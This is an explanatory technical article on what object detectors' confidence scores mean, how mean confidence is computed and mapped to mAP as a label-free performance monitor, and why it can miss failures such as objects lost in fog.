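# Detector confidence scores as predictors of detection performance

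## What does a detector's confidence score mean?

An object detector is a program, today usually a neural network, that finds and locates objects of known classes in an image, such as cars, pedestrians or traffic signs. It returns a list of detections, each consisting of a rectangular box, a class label ("car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors learn from images in which human annotators have drawn a box around every object and named its class. These annotations are called the ground truth.

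Developers use detectors to count vehicles and to follow a ball through a football match. They also use them where an error can injure people, such as in automated driving. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study another such use, detecting the runway during landing, and warn that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong.

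Whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right depends on how the detector computes the score and what counts as right.

### From image to output

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that works in two stages. For a street photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the detector uses a grid of about 60 by 40 positions. At each position it places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidate boxes. A small network then gives each candidate an "objectness" score, which estimates the probability that the box holds an object of any class, and adjusts the box to fit better.

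Many of these candidates cover the same car. To reduce this duplication, non-maximum suppression (NMS) sorts the candidates by score, keeps the top one, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes measure 100 by 50 pixels and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33.

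With a limit of 0.7, NMS leaves about 2,000 candidates. In their main tests, Ren and colleagues pass at most the 300 highest-scoring ones to the second stage, an earlier detector called Fast R-CNN (Girshick, 2015). It computes a score for every class in each remaining region, along with a refined box, and then applies NMS again, separately for each class.

The list can still contain many boxes with very low scores. A deployed system therefore has an operating threshold, say 0.5, and outputs only the boxes that score at or above it.

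NMS has no access to the ground truth, so it keeps the box with the highest score, which may not be the one that fits best. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) slightly overstates what NMS does by describing it as "retaining only the most accurate" boxes.

### How different designs produce the score

The second stage of Faster R-CNN ends in a softmax. For K classes, the network produces K + 1 raw numbers for each region, one per class and one for "background". The softmax raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. Raw numbers of 3 for car, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The detection is then a car with a confidence score of 0.84.

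In training, Girshick minimises −log p, where p is the score a region receives for its true class. A region counts as a car if its IoU with an annotated car is at least 0.5, and regions with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 count as background. Box quality affects the score only through this cut-off. A region that fits the car tightly and one that cuts off its bonnet both have a target of 1 if their IoU is at least 0.5.

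Two further details limit what the softmax score can mean:

- The score belongs to the region that entered the second stage. The refined box comes from a separate output layer, and the score does not measure how well the refinement went.
- Girshick fills a quarter of each training batch with object regions. Even a perfect fit would give probabilities for that mixture, which need not match the mixture of regions on a real street.

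RetinaNet, the detector introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), has no second stage. It scores about 100,000 anchors in a single pass and applies an independent sigmoid to each class, which turns a raw number z into 1/(1 + e^−z). There is no background output, and the scores need not add up to 1, so a van can score high as both a car and a truck. The raw numbers from the example above, 3 for car and 1 for cyclist, would become 0.95 and 0.73. Scores from different designs are therefore not directly comparable.

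The training targets are again ones and zeros. An anchor that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated object gets a target of 1 for that object's class and 0 for all other classes. An anchor whose IoU is below 0.4 with every object gets a target of 0 for all classes, and anchors in between are ignored in training. The IoU is computed for the anchor before the network adjusts the box.

Nearly all of the 100,000 anchors show background, and their many small losses would together outweigh the losses from the few that show objects. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply the usual loss, −log p, by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, rises. The resulting focal loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p. With γ = 2, the value they prefer, the focal loss at p = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than the usual loss.

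Detectors with a different architecture have also adopted the sigmoid with focal loss. Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced DETR, which has no anchors and no NMS, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). It fills a fixed number of slots, 100 in the original version, each with either a box and a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every annotated object with exactly one slot, based on both class score and box fit. The original DETR uses a softmax. *Deformable DETR* (2020) replaced its classification loss with focal loss and raised the number of slots to 300. *Fear of Memorizing Objects* (2026) still trains its detector's confidence output this way, for a detector that searches for an object from its CAD model.

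In the DETR family, box quality influences confidence scores indirectly. It is one factor in which slot an object is assigned to, but that slot's training target is 1 no matter how loosely its box fits.

In the first version of YOLO, the confidence score also reflects how well the box fits the object. The detector divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) defines the confidence of a box as Pr(object) × IoU. The target is 0 if the cell contains no object, and otherwise the IoU between the predicted box and the annotated one. At test time, the detector multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the class, given that an object is there. A box confidence of 0.7 and a class probability of 0.9 give a final score of 0.63.

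A perfectly trained YOLO of this kind would give 0.7 to a box with an IoU of 0.7, even when the class is beyond doubt and the box is good enough to count as correct. The number is closer to an expected overlap than to a chance of success. (This applies to the first version. Different developers have produced the later ones, and anyone who relies on their scores should check how each computes them.)

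Multiplying two confidences also lowers the score, because the product of two numbers below 1 is smaller than either of them. For example, 0.9 times 0.9 is 0.81. *Improvement of Classification in One-Stage Detector* (2020), which adds an object confidence to RetinaNet, addresses this with a weighted geometric mean, which would return 0.9 in the same example.

Many detectors after YOLO estimated box quality separately and multiplied the estimate into the class score. *Generalized Focal Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that this estimate could be far too high on background, because it was trained only on regions that contain objects. Some patches of plain background had a predicted IoU above 0.9. Li and colleagues instead merge the two numbers into one score, whose training target is the IoU of the predicted box for the true class and 0 for background.

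### Matching, precision, recall and mAP

An evaluator judges a detector by comparing its output with the ground truth. A detection is a true positive if its class is correct and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. Each object can match only one detection, so a second box on the same car is also a false positive. An object without a matching detection is a false negative.

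Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Suppose a street image contains four cars and the detector returns four boxes, all labeled "car". The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score, with precision and recall recalculated after each row.

| Score | IoU with nearest car | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
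|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 (car 1) | true positive | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 (car 2) | false positive | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 (car 3) | true positive | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | 0 (a shadow) | false positive | 2/4 | 2/4 |

Car 4 has no box. Car 2 has a poor box, which counts as two errors because the detection is a false positive and the car is a false negative.

Each operating threshold corresponds to one row of this table. At 0.7, the system keeps three boxes, with a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1/2. At 0.85, it keeps two boxes, and precision falls to 1/2 and recall to 1/4. A higher threshold usually raises precision, but here it removes a correct box and keeps a wrong one.

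Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. In the example, recall rises from 0 to 1/4 at a precision of 1, then from 1/4 to 1/2 at a precision of 2/3, and goes no further. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67, or about 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. The example has only one class and one image, so its per-frame mAP is also about 0.42.

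The mAP depends on the IoU limit. At a limit of 0.8, only the first box passes and the mAP is 0.25. At 0.3, the box on car 2 also passes and the mAP is 0.75. For this reason, COCO, a large public benchmark of annotated photographs, averages over several limits. Papers that report COCO results usually write "AP" instead of "mAP".

### mAP uses the scores only to rank

The calculation above used the scores only to rank the boxes. If 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 were replaced with 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the mAP would still be 0.42, provided that no threshold removed the boxes first. The new scores would be far too low as probabilities, since the detector is right half the time. Swapping the second and third boxes in the ranking, however, would raise the mAP to 0.50.

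Any other change that preserves the order of the scores also leaves mAP unchanged. Since mAP treats each class separately, halving every pedestrian score and leaving the car scores alone would not affect it. If fog lowered all the scores in one image by the same factor, the per-frame mAP of that image would not change. The mAP of the whole dataset could change, because it ranks detections from all images together.

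An experiment by Lin and colleagues illustrates how a detector can have one of these qualities without the other. They trained RetinaNet with the focal loss and reached 34.0 mAP on COCO. They reached 33.9 with another loss of similar shape, which applies the ordinary loss to σ(4x), where σ is the sigmoid and x is the network's raw output, and divides the result by 4. But the reported score is σ(x), and the two losses favour different values of it. If 90% of a group of candidates are real objects, the alternative loss is lowest when σ(4x) = 0.9, which gives x = 0.55 and a reported score of 0.63. (The experiments also used a class weight, which lowers the score further.) A detector could therefore reach almost the same mAP while its scores for such a group, even after ideal training, were 27 percentage points below the frequency with which it was right.

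Benchmark practice sometimes makes this worse. When DETR's best answer for a slot is "no object", Carion and colleagues replace it in the evaluation with the second-best class and that class's score. This adds 2 points of mAP, since extra boxes at the bottom of the ranking lower mAP very little and occasionally match an object. For another task, in which every pixel needs a label, they first discard all detections with a confidence below 85%. Anyone reading DETR's scores needs to know which of the two lists they come from.

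The ranking still matters. Ren and colleagues removed the objectness scores from the first stage and picked candidates at random instead. With 1,000 candidates, mAP fell only from 56.3% to 55.8%. With 100, it fell from 55.1% to 44.6%, because when so few candidates are kept, the ranking determines which objects can be detected. Ranking also improves when the score accounts for box quality. On COCO, Li and colleagues raised one detector from 38.0 to 39.6 mAP with a separate quality estimate, and to 39.9 with their merged score.

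### Three readings of "0.9"

A confidence score can be read as a **ranking value**, where 0.9 means only that the detection ranks above one scored 0.8 by the same detector. Every design described above is meant to provide at least this ranking, and mAP uses the scores only to rank detections. The ranking doesn't indicate how often a detection scored 0.9 is correct.

A score can be read as **the probability that the class is right**. A score of 0.9 then means that of 100 "car" boxes with that score, 90 are on cars. The softmax of Faster R-CNN comes closest to this by design, subject to the limits of its training mixture. The box on car 2 in the example counts as correct under this reading because it is on a car, although it is badly placed.

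A confidence score can mean **the probability that the whole detection is right**. A score of 0.9 then means that 90 of 100 such detections have the right class and a box that reaches the IoU threshold. Safety engineers usually need this reading, but it is incomplete without a stated threshold. If ten detections each score 0.9 and correctly identify a car, nine might have an IoU above 0.5 and only six an IoU above 0.75. The score would be exact at a threshold of 0.5 and 30 percentage points too high at 0.75.

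Calibration, the agreement between scores and the frequency of being correct, normally concerns this last reading. None of the training targets above matches it exactly. RetinaNet's cutoff of 0.5 looks similar, but it applies to the anchor, not the final box. The merged score of Li and colleagues is trained to predict overlap, so if it were perfect, every detection with a score of 0.7 would be correct at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75.

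All three readings concern boxes that the detector has returned. Car 4 has no row in the table and therefore no score. The network may well have computed a small number for a candidate box around it, but the operating threshold removed that box. NMS can also remove a correct box when one car stands partly behind another and their boxes overlap. When Carion and colleagues tested NMS on DETR's final output, it deleted some correct boxes and mAP fell slightly. Objects whose boxes are removed in either way are missing from the output, and so from any figure calculated from its scores.

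## How are the scores of single objects turned into one figure for an image, and why is this cheap?

A detector scores each object separately, but its user often wants one figure for how far to trust its output on the whole image. The simplest is the average of the scores, which a computer can calculate in negligible time. The choices involved are less simple, and some require labelled images.

### Mean confidence and its threshold

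For an image whose detections have the scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the mean confidence at threshold t is

C(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

where the sum runs over the detections that score at least t, and N is the number of those detections. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, average the scores above 0.5 for a detector of cars and people. They treat a low mean as a warning that performance may have dropped.

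Suppose a detector returns five boxes with scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.83, 0.40 and 0.15.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Calculation | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 3.25 / 5 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.10 / 4 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.70 / 3 | 0.90 |

The image and the detector are the same in every row. Raising the threshold t removes the lowest scores, so it can never lower the mean as long as at least one box remains. The mean also always lies between t and 1, so with a threshold of 0.5, an alarm set to go off when the mean drops below 0.4 would never go off.

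The threshold can also make the mean jump. If a pedestrian enters the scene above and gets a score of 0.55, the mean at threshold 0.5 falls from 0.90 to 0.81. If fog then lowers that score to 0.49, the pedestrian's box disappears and the mean rises back to 0.90, even though the system now misses the pedestrian.

Averaging the scores of everything the network returns does not solve this, because the mean would mostly reflect how many objects are in the picture. If five of DETR's 100 slots hold objects scored 0.9 and the other 95 have a best class score of 0.02, the mean is 0.064. With ten objects at 0.9, it would be 0.108.

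To score a whole set of images, the user must also decide how to weight them. Suppose one image has a single detection at 0.9 and another has nine detections at 0.6. Averaging all ten detections gives 0.63, because the crowded image counts nine times as much as the other. Averaging within each image first, and then across the two images, weights them equally and gives 0.75.

### Averaging pixels first

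Some detectors score pixels instead of boxes. *Confidence Estimation for Object Detection in Document Images* (Boillet, Kermorvant and Paquet, 2023) uses such a detector to find pages and lines of handwriting in scans of historical documents. The detector computes class probabilities for every pixel and assigns the pixel to the most probable class. It then joins connected pixels of the same class into objects and drops any smaller than 50 pixels.

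Boillet and colleagues average in two steps, first over the pixels within each object and then over the objects:

confidence = (1/K) × Σₖ (mean pixel probability of object k)

where K is the number of objects. If a page of 9,000 pixels has a mean probability of 0.95 and a fragment of 1,000 pixels has 0.65, the two-step average is 0.80. A single average over all 10,000 pixels would be 0.92, because the large object would outweigh the small one.

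This version has no explicit score threshold, but assigning pixels to classes has a similar effect. If the only classes are "object" and "background", every pixel assigned to an object has an object probability of at least 0.5, so the figure for the image cannot fall below 0.5.

### Counting confident predictions

Researchers in image classification, where a model gives each image a single label, have developed several related figures. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, compare their own method with two of them:

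- The **prediction score** is the share of images whose highest softmax value exceeds a cut-off. The evaluator assumes that the model has classified these images correctly and the others wrongly.
- The **entropy score** is the share of images whose entropy lies below a cut-off. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the K classes, and is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, divided by log K. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes have the same.

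Somebody has to choose the cut-off in both cases. Sun and colleagues found that a cut-off that sometimes worked well on one collection of test images gave poor estimates on another.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), introduced by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, derives the cut-off from labelled validation images. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, write the rule as

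t* = the t that minimises | share of validation images with confidence above t − validation accuracy |

If a classifier gets 80 of 100 validation images right, t* is a value that 80 of the 100 confidences exceed. If the confidences of 65 out of 100 new images exceed t*, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The model can be wrong on six of the 80 images above the cut-off, provided that it is right on six of the 20 below. Garg and colleagues explain that these two kinds of error balance on the validation data, and that the estimate is useful on other data if the cut-off carries over. ATC also works when scores are too high throughout. If a model's confidences are all squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1 without changing their order, the cut-off moves up with them.

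### What changes for detectors

A classifier makes exactly one prediction per image, so the share of correct predictions is its accuracy. For a detector, that share is its precision, which does not account for the objects it missed.

*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless applies these figures to detection by computing them from the softmax outputs of the detected boxes. It calls the plain mean "average confidence". *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) computes the same figures from the boxes' confidence scores.

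Yang and colleagues try many cut-offs on labelled images and keep those that make the figure correlate most strongly with mAP. For a RetinaNet vehicle detector, they choose 0.95 for the prediction score, 0.3 for the entropy score and 0.4 for ATC. Yoo and colleagues use the same settings.

ATC therefore loses its defining rule, because its cut-off no longer matches a known accuracy. The detection version used by Yang and colleagues seems to be the mean of the scores above the cut-off, which is mean confidence with a threshold of 0.4. If it were still the share of boxes above a cut-off, it would be the same measure as the prediction score, and the same search should have given the same cut-off for both. The search gave 0.95 for the prediction score and 0.4 for ATC. Yang and colleagues also report average confidence and ATC in a single row for pedestrians, which supports the same reading.

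For the five scores in the example, the prediction score at 0.95 is 1/5, or 0.20. The mean of the scores at or above 0.4 is 0.775, and the share of boxes at or above 0.4 is 0.80. The fourth box scores exactly 0.4, so a rule of "above 0.4" would change the mean to 0.90 and the share to 0.60. Anyone comparing published ATC values for detectors should check which calculation was used.

Entropy causes a different problem. Consider each score as a choice between "object" and "background":

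| Score | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 |

The box at 0.15 has a lower entropy than the one at 0.83 because a score of 0.15 fairly clearly indicates background. A box scored 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29, so an entropy cut-off of 0.3 would accept it as a correct detection. This can't happen with a classifier, which always reports its most probable label.

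Removing the low-scoring boxes first avoids the error. But above a score of 0.5, entropy falls steadily as the score rises, and an entropy of 0.3 corresponds to a score of about 0.95. For a detector with one class, the entropy score would then select almost exactly the same boxes as the prediction score at 0.95. The entropy score can add information only when the probability can spread among several classes.

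### A frame without detections

If no score reaches the threshold, N is zero and the mean is undefined. The shares of boxes above or below a cut-off are also undefined when there are no boxes. Rahman and colleagues use the mean of the scores above 0.5, but their definition does not cover images without such scores, so a vehicle that uses this mean needs an added rule for them.

Two very different situations lead to an empty list. The road may be empty and the detector right. Or there may be three pedestrians in fog whose boxes all score 0.3, so that the detector is in effect blind. A rule based only on the list must treat both alike:

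- **Set the mean to 0.** The system raises an alarm in both situations. It catches the blind detector but also warns the driver on every empty stretch of road.
- **Set the mean to 1.** The system stays silent in both situations. A camera with a covered lens would get the best possible rating.
- **Skip the frame.** The system again stays silent, and the average for a whole drive covers only the frames in which the detector found something. If it goes blind in 200 of 1,000 frames, those 200 do not lower the result at all.
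- **Keep the last value.** This bridges a gap of a few frames, but a detector that fails suddenly on a clear day would keep its good rating.

A lower threshold makes empty lists rarer but still doesn't distinguish an empty road from a foggy one where the detector misses objects. At a threshold of 0.05, the empty road might produce a few background boxes with a mean score of 0.1, while the foggy road produces a mean of 0.3. The detector would then appear to perform better on the foggy road, even though its result was right only on the empty one.

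Some other label-free signals do have a value on an empty frame, but it can be misleading. Rahman and colleagues also test the number of boxes scored above 0.5, on the assumption that crowded scenes may be harder. Zero boxes would then be the most reassuring result. Boillet and colleagues run the detector several times with small random disturbances and calculate the variance in the number of objects found. They treat a variance of 0 as a likely sign of a correct detection, but ten runs that all find nothing also have a variance of 0.

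Published tests give little guidance on which rule to choose. For their vehicle experiments, Yang and colleagues provide 250 images from each source. According to the code page for *Bounding Box Stability*, these images all contain vehicles, so none shows an empty road. The researchers also average over whole sets of images, where a single empty list hardly affects the result. A developer who wants an alarm for each frame should test the chosen rule on images without objects and on images where the detector has missed every object.

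### From a score to an estimated mAP

None of these figures is an estimate of mAP, so a further step has to convert them to the mAP scale. For example, the vehicle detector that Yang and colleagues study has an mAP between 25% and 41% on ten public datasets, but a mean confidence computed at a threshold of 0.5 can't fall below 50%.

The approach comes from *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020), which defines the task for classifiers as predicting a trained model's accuracy on a set of unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues extend it to detectors and mAP as follows.

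1. They take ten datasets with annotated vehicles and draw 250 images from each.
2. They create 50 altered versions of each group of 250. For each version they pick three changes at random from a list of seven, which includes brightness, sharpness, colour temperature and rotation. The annotations carry over from the originals. The result is 500 labelled sample sets.
3. They run the detector on every sample set, and compute both the label-free score and the true mAP.
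4. They fit a straight line, mAP = w₀ + w₁ × score, by least squares.
5. For new, unlabelled images, they compute the score and read the estimated mAP off the line.

To test the method, they leave out one source at a time, fit the line to the 450 sample sets from the other nine sources, and estimate the mAP on up to 5,000 unaltered images from the one left out.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that sample sets with a mean confidence (C) of 0.70 have an mAP of 20%, and those with 0.80 have 35%. The line through these points is mAP = −0.85 + 1.5 × C. It gives an estimated mAP of 27.5% for new images with a mean confidence of 0.75, and 50% for images with 0.90.

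The scores need not be calibrated, because the line corrects any constant error in them. If a detector's scores are always 0.1 too high, for example, w₀ makes up the difference. But the line is valid only for the settings that produced it. Suppose it was made with a threshold of 0.5, and a user applies it to the mean of all scores above 0.3. If the five scores in the example are typical of the images, the mean drops from 0.90 to 0.775 and the estimated mAP from 50% to 31%, although the detector's output is unchanged. Changing the detector or the IoU limit also requires a new line.

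A straight line can also predict an impossible mAP. The one above gives −10% for a mean confidence of 0.50. Yoo and colleagues note that most of Yang and colleagues' sets of altered images have an mAP around 25% or 35%, and few are below 15%, so the lower part of the line is based on little data. They instead build their sample sets from ten kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. These 50 combinations per source cover mAPs from nearly 0% to about 40%.

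Yoo and colleagues also try separate lines for sample sets below and above 5% mAP. To choose a line, a user without labels would need to know whether the mAP is above 5%, but the mAP is what they want to estimate.

The regression estimates mAP for a set of images. Yang and colleagues report fairly low errors for their own box-based score with about 50 or more test images, and Yoo and colleagues find stable results for theirs with more than 150. The estimated mAP therefore suits questions such as "how well does this detector work in our city?". For a single frame, the user can rely only on the mean confidence itself or on a monitor trained on individual images.

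### What the average costs at run time

Once the detector has processed an image, calculating the mean takes one addition per detection and a division. It requires:

- no labels for the new images;
- no further pass of the image through the network;
- no second model;
- no access to the detector's internals, since the final list of boxes is enough.

The last point matters to a company that buys a finished camera unit and receives only boxes, labels and scores from it. (If the supplier has already removed all boxes below 0.5, however, the buyer can't compute a mean with a lower threshold.)

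Other label-free signals require more computation. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction several times, each time setting some of the network's internal values to zero at random. If the results differ greatly, the detector is probably unsure. Boillet and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 repetitions and settled on ten, because 25 and 50 brought no improvement. One variant also computes an mAP between each result and every other, which takes 90 comparisons per image for ten results.

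Yang and colleagues make only one extra pass with dropout and measure how far the boxes move. Yoo and colleagues point out that this still doubles the computation needed to run the detector. Their own method avoids the second pass by comparing the final boxes with the candidates that NMS removed. It therefore needs access to those candidates and doesn't work with detectors that don't use NMS, such as DETR.

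An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose answers the system compares. Five networks need about five times as much training, memory and computation as one. The "ensemble" of Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues instead averages several confidence measures for classification and segmentation, all computed from the output of one network, so it needs much less of these resources.

A trained monitor can also need little computation to run. Rahman and colleagues feed a small network values that the detector has already computed, and Boillet and colleagues train a regression model on the sizes, shapes and positions of the detected objects.

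| Signal | Extra work per image | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | one short calculation | final scores |
| Candidate comparison (Yoo and colleagues) | comparison of boxes | boxes before NMS |
| Box stability (Yang and colleagues) | one detector pass and matching of boxes | internal feature maps |
| Monte Carlo dropout (Boillet and colleagues) | ten detector passes | a network trained with dropout |
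| Ensemble of five | four detector passes | five trained networks |
| Trained monitor (Rahman and colleagues) | one pass of a small network | internal feature maps |
| Trained regressor (Boillet and colleagues) | one small regression model | final objects |

A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a detector needs 20 milliseconds per pass, there is ample time to average its scores. One additional pass would bring the total to 40 milliseconds, and ten additional passes would bring it to 220. Parallel hardware can shorten the wait, but it does the same amount of computation and needs space and power in the vehicle.

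The difference matters less when the work is not urgent. Boillet and colleagues use their confidence figures to choose pages for human annotators, and a few more seconds per page would hardly delay that work.

### What it costs before first use

Computing the average at run time requires no labels, but choosing its threshold well requires labelled images. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a detector with 31 classes for wildlife cameras in the UK. It sets the operating threshold at 0.620, the value with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on labelled validation images. Developers who evaluate a detector already have such images, so choosing a threshold for familiar conditions takes little extra work.

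The threshold is a greater problem when the detector was developed elsewhere. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) examines large pretrained models that detect whatever objects a user describes in words. The same object can score 0.78 with one description and 0.15 with another, so at a threshold of 0.5 the wording would determine whether the object is included in the average. Without labelled images from the place of use, the user can take a threshold from synthetic or similar data, or annotate a small set of images and lose the advantage of working without annotations.

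Estimating mAP takes much more preparation. The 500 sample sets of Yang and colleagues contain 125,000 images, and the detector must process all of them before anyone can fit the line. These images are altered versions of 2,500 originals, so they require less annotation than their number suggests. Finding enough different datasets that define and mark objects in the same way is harder. Yang and colleagues found only five suitable datasets for a detector of vehicles and pedestrians.

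Trained monitors also need labels. Rahman and colleagues reserve 20% of their annotated images for the monitor, and the detector may not train on them. Boillet and colleagues train their regression model on the same images as the detector, including 9,432 annotated pages for handwritten lines. Mean confidence has a clear advantage here only if the user doesn't need an mAP.

A user who only wants an alarm can skip the regression, but still has to choose a threshold for the mean score. One way is to record the means on ordinary drives and set the threshold so that the lowest 5% trigger the alarm. This needs no labels, and the alarm should sound about as often in similar conditions. To find out how many alarms coincide with real failures, someone has to annotate a sample of the frames.

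For every new version of the detector, the developer can reuse the annotations but must check the threshold, run the sample sets again and fit a new line, because retraining can shift the scores.

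## What would the average tell us if every score were right?

The regression described above needs labelled images to convert mean confidence to mAP. It would still need them if the detector were perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, exactly 80% of detections scored 0.8 were correct. Mean confidence would then estimate precision, but not recall, F1 or mAP, because these also depend on the objects that the detector missed.

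### Why the mean equals expected precision

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

For a detector, "correct" here means a true positive at a stated IoU limit. If detection i has a probability sᵢ of being correct, it contributes sᵢ true positives on average. Expected values add up, so for N detections

expected true positives = Σ sᵢ

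expected precision = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ = mean confidence

Three detections with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 contain 2.4 true positives on average, which is a precision of 0.80. The sum is valid even if the errors are linked, for example because the same glare affects all three boxes.

The boxes above the operating threshold are still calibrated, because the threshold selects them only by score and calibration holds at every score.

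For a classifier, the same reasoning gives the expected accuracy. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance* proves that, under certain assumptions, average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy, meaning it is right on average and approaches the true value as the number of predictions grows.

### One image or a whole dataset

Calibration alone doesn't make scores informative. If 75% of a detector's boxes are correct and it gives every box a score of 0.75, it is perfectly calibrated. Its mean score is correct for the dataset, but the mean is the same in every frame, so it can't be used to find the frames where the detector does badly.

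The definition pools detections from all images, so errors in different images can cancel out. Suppose half of a detector's boxes come from clear images and half from foggy ones, and all of them score 0.8. If 95% of the boxes in clear images and 65% of those in foggy images are correct, then 80% of all boxes are correct and the detector is perfectly calibrated under this definition. The mean score of 0.80 matches the pooled precision, but it is 15 percentage points too low for the clear images and 15 too high for the foggy ones.

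A claim about one image needs a stronger condition:

P(detection i is correct | this image) = sᵢ

Nobody can check directly whether every score is right, because each image occurs only once. A developer can only check the scores for groups of images, such as those taken at night or in rain.

The pooled estimate also depends on the mix of images. If 80% of the boxes came from fog, the pooled precision would fall to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71, while the mean would stay at 0.80. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the correct answer for each image does not. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Kivimäki (2025) identifies damaged calibration as the problem this shift causes for score-based estimates.

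Even if the stronger condition holds, the precision of a single frame can differ greatly from its expected value. Two detections scored 0.92 and 0.88 have an expected precision of 0.90, but their actual precision can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If their errors are independent, both are correct 81% of the time. With 200 independent detections scored 0.9, the actual precision is typically within about two percentage points of 0.90.

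### Why recall, F1 and mAP do not follow

With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the two simpler measures are

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The sum of the scores gives the expected TP, and N minus that sum gives the expected FP. The list of detections does not contain the information needed to calculate FN.

Average precision also depends on the number of real objects, so the scores alone don't determine it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write it as Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the n-th threshold. In the street image with four cars and four boxes, average precision was 0.42. If there had been eight cars and the detector had returned the same four boxes, with the same scores and precision, it would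 have been 0.21.

Classifiers don't have this problem. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, estimate precision, recall and F1 when some of the correct labels are missing, as happens in fraud detection when labels arrive late. They treat each missing label as a random draw with a calibrated probability. Suppose a model gives four transactions fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and flags the first two. The flagged transactions contain 1.6 frauds on average and the others 0.4, so the estimated recall is 1.6 / 2.0, or 0.80. (This is an approximation, because the denominator is itself uncertain. Dervovic and Cashmore draw the missing labels many times to obtain a whole distribution.)

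This works because the bank has a complete list of transactions, including those the model didn't flag. Segmentation also provides a complete list, since every pixel has a probability. Li and colleagues use such probabilities to estimate several performance measures in medical images.

A detector has no comparable list of rejected cases. Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out that evaluators leave out true negatives because an image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not return. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the box it should have returned is among all the others it did not return.

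### The same street in fog

The table shows an example frame with six objects of one class in clear weather, light fog and dense fog. The operating threshold is 0.5, and all the boxes are correct.

| | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62, 0.54 | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Objects found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
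| Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| F1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Per-frame mAP | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

In dense fog, the detector misses four of the six objects, yet its mean confidence is the highest of the three conditions. An alarm set to go off when mean confidence falls below 0.80 would go off in light fog, where the detector finds every object, but not in dense fog.

Weak detections drop out, like the pedestrian whose score fell to 0.49 in the earlier example, and the system averages only the scores that remain. The two objects still visible in the fog had a mean score of 0.935 in clear weather. Removing the other four therefore raises the mean from 0.85 to 0.935, and the fog then lowers it to 0.90. The mean is higher than it was in clear weather even though both remaining objects have lower scores.

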